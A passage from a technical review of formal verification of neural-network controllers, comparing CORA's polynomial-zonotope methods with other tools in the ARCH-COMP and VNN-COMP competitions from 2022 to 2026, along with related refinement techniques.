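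The times are a less reliable comparison than the count, because Kochdumper and colleagues ran only their own method, on a quad-core laptop-class processor, and took the other times from three earlier publications. This was reasonable, since each tool's developers had tuned its settings themselves, but it means the times reflect differences between machines as well as methods. A difference between 2 and 4 seconds therefore means little. Hardware alone probably does not explain a difference between 2 and 312 seconds, although software and settings may still account for much of it.

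JuliaReach's developers later improved their code and settings, and by 2026 the tool needed 7 seconds for the unicycle, about the same as CORA. The large gap in the table was therefore not inherent to the two kinds of set.

### CORA in ARCH-COMP, 2022 to 2025

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" between tools that verify dynamical systems, and its AINNCS category covers systems controlled by neural networks. The tools' developers agree on the benchmarks and report their results together. They don't rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools over others. CORA's entries have used polynomial zonotopes every year.

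CORA first took part in ARCH-COMP in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). Without splitting the initial set, it proved the property or found a violation in nine of the ten benchmarks, all but a spacecraft docking task. The slowest of the nine was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which took CORA 3,943 seconds, compared with 647 for POLAR. For this benchmark, CORA used a quadratic approximation in the network's first nonlinear layer and linear ones in the rest.

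Each team ran its tool on its own machine that year, so even these figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to qualify the 2022 paper's findings. On TORA with a sigmoid controller, POLAR took 0.4 seconds and CORA took 11.4.

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) report in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that all tools now ran on the same hardware, with the same ten benchmarks as before. CORA began refining its approximations automatically. In 2022 it had accepted a simulated run that broke the specification as evidence of a violation, but ordinary simulations contain numerical errors. Since 2023 it has recomputed such runs with reachability analysis, so that the violations it reports are proved.

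In 2024 the organisers added a navigation task and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and changed three specifications. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report that CORA took 215 seconds on the quadrotor. CORA verified CartPole only from a smaller initial set and could not verify one of the two navigation controllers. CROWN-Reach entered for the first time. It bounds the network's output with linear functions, uses Taylor models for the system, and splits the initial set into many parts that it can process in parallel.

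Some results look like progress only because the specifications changed. CORA found a violation in the single pendulum task in 2022 and verified the task in 2024, but the largest starting angle had dropped from 1.2 to 1.175 by then.

CORA's developers then tuned its settings for every benchmark. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quadrotor time fell to 30 seconds, a sevenfold improvement on the same hardware. CORA also verified the remaining navigation controller, this time by splitting the initial set recursively, which was the only additional instance any returning tool verified that year.

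ARCH-COMP's Airplane results cannot be soundly compared with the airplane result in the 2022 paper, because that paper does not state its initial set. Kochdumper and colleagues verified an airplane system in 7 seconds, whereas CORA and competing tools have found violations in ARCH-COMP's version. Both results can be correct only if the tasks differ. In ARCH-COMP, three velocities and three angles can each start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the angles must never exceed 1, so some runs start on the boundary.

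### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition reused the 12 benchmarks of the previous two years, and CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 instances for CORA because several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition. CORA verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown, as in 2025.

Eight of the 23 instances in these totals come from VerticalCAS, a system of nine small networks that advises pilots to climb or descend. CORA does not support such a system directly, so its developers wrote a special algorithm for it. CORA's runs also fix a rule for choosing the pilot's acceleration, while the original specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose.

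CORA verified CartPole only after its developers cut the radius of the initial set to 40% of its original size in each dimension. The set has four dimensions, so this left less than 3% of the original volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so small errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CROWN-Reach also verified 14 instances, but all with the full initial set, so it verified one more than CORA on the tasks as specified.

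The following table gives the time in seconds that each tool took on the instances it verified. Brackets show how many parts CROWN-Reach or JuliaReach split the initial set into.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |
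| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Navigation, standard | 412 | 135 (640) | not verified |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |

On the easier instances, no tool is consistently fastest. The table omits immrax because immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously, which changes the system. On the single pendulum, for example, it found a violation that doesn't occur when the controller acts at fixed intervals.

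Polynomial zonotopes achieve their best result on the quadrotor benchmark. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Splitting these ranges takes a lot of computation, because halving all six already produces 64 parts. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only when the initial ranges were reduced to a hundredth of their original width.

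The result shows that a tool with tight sets can avoid very many splits, but the shape of the sets does not explain the whole factor of 100. CORA and CROWN-Reach also use different algorithms for the drone's motion, and CORA's own time fell from 215 to 30 seconds in one year of tuning.

CORA did less well on the double pendulum, a benchmark in which a network must keep two linked arms upright. The benchmark includes a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, but the names are misleading because the more robust one violates its own, stricter specification. For the less robust controller, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it by splitting the initial set into 225 and 72 parts, respectively. CORA can also split the initial set, as it did on the navigation task, so this failure may be due more to the settings its developers chose than to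 limits of the method.

Spacecraft docking has remained unsolved since 2022. A spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds, and its permitted speed depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulations look stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time", so the enclosure is already too loose before CORA checks the speed limit. The nonlinear specification, which Sasaki and colleagues blame, therefore can't be the whole explanation for CORA's failure. JuliaReach can prove the property if the initial velocity ranges are half as wide.

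### Controllers trained for verification

The navigation task tests whether set-based training makes a controller easier to verify. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to avoid a square obstacle and must be in a goal region near the origin after six seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The standard controller is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights using individual states. The robust controller is trained with set-based training, which represents uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusts the weights using the whole set.

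CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds. The standard controller took 412 seconds, about 180 times as long, and required recursive splitting. A plausible reason is that set-based training tends to produce networks whose outputs vary little across nearby states, which keeps the reachable set small from one cycle to the next.

Other tools also did better with the robust controller, including tools that do not use polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach needed 25 parts and 22 seconds for the robust controller, and 640 parts and 135 seconds for the standard one. JuliaReach verified only the robust controller, as did NNV, which uses star sets, in 2025. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the comparison covers one pair of controllers on one task. It is still larger than most differences between tools in the 2026 table, which suggests that changing the controller can help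 more than changing the verifier.

On the standard controller, CORA had to split as well and lost its advantage, taking three times as long as CROWN-Reach, which uses simpler enclosures of the network.

None of these controllers has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks when analysing them on their own. They suggest that the difficulty may come from the repeated interaction between network and system. CartPole and docking fit that explanation, since CORA could not verify either task from the full initial set even though their controllers are small.

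## Tighter sets or more splitting: refinements and VNN-COMP, 2023 to 2026

Splitting takes a lot of computation in a control loop because the verifier has to propagate every part through every cycle. In open-loop verification each part passes through the network only once, so a verifier can handle many more parts. Loose sets that are quick to compute and easy to split are therefore a viable alternative to tight sets that take long to compute.

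### The ACAS Xu test

The open-loop experiment in the 2022 paper combined both approaches. Kochdumper and colleagues took five ACAS Xu networks, each paired with a property to verify, from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for open-loop verifiers. Whenever the computed output set was too loose to settle a property, they split the input set and tried again on each part. They ran the method on the competition's machine and took the other tools' times from the 2021 and 2022 results. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

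| Network and property | Polynomial zonotopes | nnenum | VeriNet | Slowest tool that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, property 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 111 |
| 2.3, property 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 12.2 |
| 3.5, property 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 34.1 |
| 4.5, property 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 5.6 |
| 5.6, property 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 40.6 |

Polynomial zonotopes had the best time of all 14 tools on the first case. On the other four, nnenum, which uses star sets, was two to six times as fast. Kochdumper and colleagues conclude only that their method is about as fast as the best tool on some problems. The table supports that but not much more, because they picked the five cases themselves. The full benchmark has 186, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

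ACAS Xu also suits input splitting unusually well. Its networks have five inputs, so halving every input range gives 32 parts. Halving every pixel's range in a 784-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit would give $2^{784}$ parts. For images, a verifier needs to compute a tighter single set or split something other than the input.

### Choosing the degree automatically

Kochdumper and colleagues had decided by hand which layers should get quadratics. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, automated the decision and allowed polynomials of higher degree. Their algorithm starts with a straight line for every neuron and then repeats three steps:

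1. It passes the input set through the network. If the output set misses the unsafe region, the property holds and the algorithm stops.
2. Otherwise it gives each neuron a score, which is the neuron's approximation error multiplied by its sensitivity.
3. It raises the degree by one in the layer with the highest scores.

If the property is still open after a fixed number of rounds, the answer is "unknown".

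Sensitivity measures how strongly a small change in a neuron's input affects the network's outputs. The algorithm computes it at a random point of the input set by backpropagation, the gradient calculation used to train networks. A neuron with an error of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.1 scores 0.02, so it matters less than one with an error of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 1, which scores 0.05.

When only a few neurons in a layer score highly, raising the others to the same degree adds no generators, because the highest degree in the layer determines how many generators come out of it. Ladner and Althoff also tried refining single neurons and found no benefit.

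Higher degrees make it harder to bound each neuron's input because they create more of the dependencies that the usual bound ignores. The algorithm therefore keeps the bounds from every earlier round and uses the tightest. This works well because the first round uses only straight lines. For a box of inputs, these produce ordinary zonotopes, whose bounds are exact and quick to compute.

The number of generators is a harder problem. A polynomial of degree $o$ turns $h$ generators into roughly $h^o$, so the algorithm reduces their number before each layer to leave room. Under a limit of one million generators, a quadratic layer may receive about 1,000, a cubic layer 100 and a layer of degree 5 only 16. Each reduction discards dependencies, and in the experiments the sets eventually "exploded" as a result.

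Ladner and Althoff prove that the enclosure converges to the exact image as the number of rounds and the generator limit go to infinity and the sampling error goes to zero. Unlike any convex enclosure, the approach therefore has no built-in minimum error. The theorem does not guarantee any level of accuracy for generator limits that a computer can handle.

### What the refinement achieved

The first experiment compared six ways of scoring neurons on random sigmoid networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer, using ten networks for each depth. Scoring by error times sensitivity gave the smallest output set for only one of the ten networks with two activation layers, but for 46 of the 50 networks with four to eight. Scoring by error alone tends to favour early layers, while including sensitivity spreads the refinements more evenly.

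Ladner and Althoff also report that their approach is up to a thousand times faster than a naive one on deep networks, with tighter results. The naive version raises the degree of every neuron in every round and can't reuse bounds, so it has to split sets just to bound the neurons' inputs. That makes it impractical for deep networks, so the speedup is little evidence of how the method compares with other verifiers.

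The second experiment used a digit classifier from VNN-COMP 2021 with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. The task is to prove that the classification stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 0.012. Ladner and Althoff took ten images that were verifiable with straight lines and increased the permitted change until verification with straight lines failed. Refinement still verified them, in 48 seconds on average. They list the increased limits for six of the images, which range from 0.0125 to 0.0257. They don't give the largest change that could be verified with straight lines for each image, so the size of the gain is unknown.

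The third was the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. With straight-line approximations throughout, CORA failed after 15 seconds. A single refinement in the first nonlinear layer was enough to verify the task in 296 seconds, compared with 1,533 for POLAR. POLAR had been the faster of the two in the 2022 competition, so CORA's lead here is not very informative. The improvement over straight lines is better evidence, because both results come from the same tool on the same task. The result also shows that the algorithm can find a useful setting by itself, since it refined the same layer that CORA's developers had chosen for their competition entry.

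### Simplifying a set before checking it

A tight output set is useful only if the verifier can check whether it intersects the unsafe region. This check is hard for a polynomial zonotope, so tools usually either enclose the set in an ordinary zonotope, which can lose the tightness, or split it recursively, which takes time. In *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, Ladner and Althoff (2024) developed their method of matching exponents for this check.

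The maximum error from changing an exponent from $a$ to $b$ is the largest value of $|x^a-x^b|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Replacing $x^3$ by $x$ gives a maximum error of 0.385, but replacing $x^{11}$ by $x^9$ gives only 0.074. The exponents should both be even or both odd, since otherwise the two powers have opposite signs for negative $x$.

To decide which generators to merge, the algorithm builds a graph with one node per generator. An arrow leads from one generator to another if their exponents agree except for one, which is smaller in the second. For each node, the algorithm keeps only the lowest-weight arrow, then merges generators along the arrows that remain. Every arrow lowers an exponent, so the graph has no cycles and the process must end. A threshold limits how far exponents can fall, and raising it preserves more of the set's shape but simplifies the set less.

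Each merge removes one dependent generator and adds one independent generator, so the total doesn't fall. But the set becomes more like an ordinary zonotope, so enclosing it in one then loses less precision. The running time grows with the square of the number of dependent generators.

Ladner and Althoff tested this on one image and a digit classifier with 256 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. When they increased the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.075, ordinary zonotopes returned "unknown" after 0.05 seconds and polynomial zonotopes did so after 0.16 seconds. Splitting the polynomial output set proved the property in 23.22 seconds, while exponent relaxation proved it in 0.27 seconds. The comparison covers only one image and omits the obvious alternative of keeping ordinary zonotopes and splitting the input or the neurons.

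A broader test on random networks compared the sizes of the final sets. For networks with ten outputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, relaxation reduced the volume of the bounding box to 0.0009 of its former value with sigmoids and 0.0004 with ReLUs. Because the volume is the product of ten side lengths, these ratios correspond to sides about half as long.

Compared with recursive splitting, a stricter baseline, relaxation produced a much smaller box on the same sigmoid networks. On the ReLU networks, its box had 802 times the volume of the one from splitting, equivalent to sides nearly twice as long. Ladner and Althoff describe the results as often very similar to those of splitting, which fits most of their measurements but not the bounding boxes of the larger ReLU networks.

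### Better polynomials of the same degree

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) improves the approximation by changing how the polynomial is chosen, while keeping the same sets and degree. It uses a Chebyshev expansion, which fits the function over a whole interval, whereas a Taylor expansion is built around one point. A verifier needs a fit over the whole interval when the input is a set.

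Chebyshev enclosures can be far tighter than Taylor enclosures. On [−1, 1], the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ is smooth and never exceeds 1, but its degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Raising the degree makes the Taylor enclosure even wider.

The cause lies in the complex numbers. This function becomes infinite at $x=\pm0.2i$, and a Taylor series around 0 converges only at points closer to 0 than that. The sigmoid has the same problem further out. For a sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x/\tau})$, where a smaller $\tau$ gives a sharper step, an expansion around $m$ converges up to a distance of

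$$d=\sqrt{m^2+\pi^2\tau^2}.$$

At $m=0$, the distance is about 3.14 for the ordinary sigmoid ($\tau=1$) and 0.31 for $\tau=0.1$. The distance is smallest at this point, which is the middle of the step. When a sigmoid switches a controller between two modes, the switch happens here.

Xie and Alanwar prove that raising the degree of a Taylor expansion cannot get past this limit, because on wider sets the error grows with the degree. The width that Chebyshev expansions can handle has no such limit and grows in proportion to the degree. In their measurements, the widest set that Taylor expansions could handle was within 2 percent of the predicted limit by degree 32. Chebyshev expansions passed the limit at about degree 20, a much higher degree than the quadratics used in the 2022 paper.

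They report gains at much lower degrees too. For softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, degree-1 Chebyshev polynomials certified a decision radius that Taylor polynomials reached only at degree 8. On a classifier with a spiral boundary between its classes, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev certified another five to seven percentage points of the input plane. In control loops, some enclosures stayed bounded where the Taylor ones diverged, and some specifications changed from "unknown" to "proven". Those proofs cover a discrete-time system, so a continuous-time system would also need a bound on its behavior between steps.

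The theory also predicts that the change won't help when the system's equations are polynomials, because there is nothing to approximate. In 280 paired runs on two such systems, the sets were identical. For functions with no singularities, such as the exponential, the theory predicts a gain of only a constant factor. The theorem doesn't cover ReLUs, which have no Taylor series at their kink.

Xie and Alanwar compare Chebyshev approximation with Taylor, but Kochdumper and colleagues had already found that regression usually beats Taylor for sigmoid and tanh. For tanh on [−1, 1], the quadratic Chebyshev approximation has an error interval about 0.11 wide, the same as regression. So switching CORA's network step from regression to Chebyshev would probably change little at low degree. The gains could be larger in the step that tracks the system's motion, where CORA uses Taylor polynomials, or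 at the higher degrees that automatic refinement can reach.

### CORA in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP compares tools that use these ideas with tools built around splitting. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the scores across benchmarks. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor (GPU).

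CORA came seventh of eight in 2024, with 251.7 points against 1,200 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) count 101 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for CORA in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, but note that they penalised correct answers in the wrong format. The number of solved instances is therefore a better guide than the score. CORA solved 828 and α,β-CROWN 2,285. If all 101 disputed answers had counted, CORA would still have reached only 929.

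The team wrote that year that CORA works "mainly using polynomial zonotopes", and also mentioned passing batches of split sets through the network on a GPU. This describes the toolbox in general, so it doesn't show how much of the 2024 result came from polynomial zonotopes.

The individual results show how much the number of inputs matters. On a benchmark of networks with two inputs, CORA solved all 32 instances, the slowest in 64 seconds. On the last 81 instances of TinyImageNet, whose colour images have 12,288 input values, CORA solved one and α,β-CROWN solved 70.

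### The change to convex sets

The CORA team described a different method for 2025. Kaulen and colleagues list its entry as using ordinary zonotopes, which enclose the outputs in a convex set, and three techniques to compensate for the lost precision.

The first is to split inputs and neurons at the same time. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero, as exact methods do, removes its approximation error. Unlike input splitting, neuron splitting can target the few neurons that cause most of the error, however many pixels the image has.

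The second is a refinement driven by the specification, which repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could still be unsafe. A single ReLU shows why this helps. Suppose its input $x$ lies in [−1, 1] and outputs below −0.2 are forbidden. The zonotope's lower edge is the line $0.5x$, so the zonotope includes outputs down to −0.5. But an output below −0.2 requires $0.5x<-0.2$, so $x<-0.4$. The verifier can discard all other inputs and check [−1, −0.4] again. The ReLU is exactly zero there, which proves the property without splitting.

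The third is to process many sets at once on a GPU. The team doesn't explain in its entry why it dropped polynomial zonotopes, but the other techniques suggest a reason. Zonotopes with the same number of generators fit into one large array, which a GPU can process efficiently, whereas polynomial zonotopes grow from layer to layer and also need their exponents tracked. Refinement would also be harder, because it would require solving polynomial inequalities instead of linear ones.

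With this entry, CORA came fourth of seven. It scored 987.2 points, compared with 1,566.9 for α,β-CROWN, 1,430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1,228.4 for PyRAT. It solved 1,872 instances, or 73 percent of α,β-CROWN's 2,575, up from 36 percent the year before. The new method probably explains part of the improvement, but the benchmarks had also changed, and CORA no longer lost a hundred answers to errors or formatting.

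None of the three tools ranked above CORA lists polynomial zonotopes among its methods. α,β-CROWN bounds the outputs with linear functions and splits the problem on a GPU, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination. PyRAT relies on zonotopes, as CORA did, so the choice of set alone doesn't explain CORA's lower rank.

CORA had two incorrect results or missing counterexamples in 2025, but this count depends on how strictly the organisers check other tools' counterexamples. Computers round numbers differently, so a counterexample that violates a property on one machine may narrowly satisfy it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, CORA's count rose to 20 and its score fell to 954.6, but it stayed fourth. The number of properties it had proved fell by 18, so the extra errors were evidently proofs that another tool's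 borderline counterexample contradicted.

Such a clash need not mean that the proof was wrong. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance changes the problem, and that a property can hold exactly but fail once it is relaxed. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs break the property only within a small tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

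CORA placed sixth in 2026, in a field that had grown to 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT also stayed ahead of CORA. Vibecheck, which had not competed in 2025, came second, and NNV, which CORA had beaten that year, also finished above CORA.
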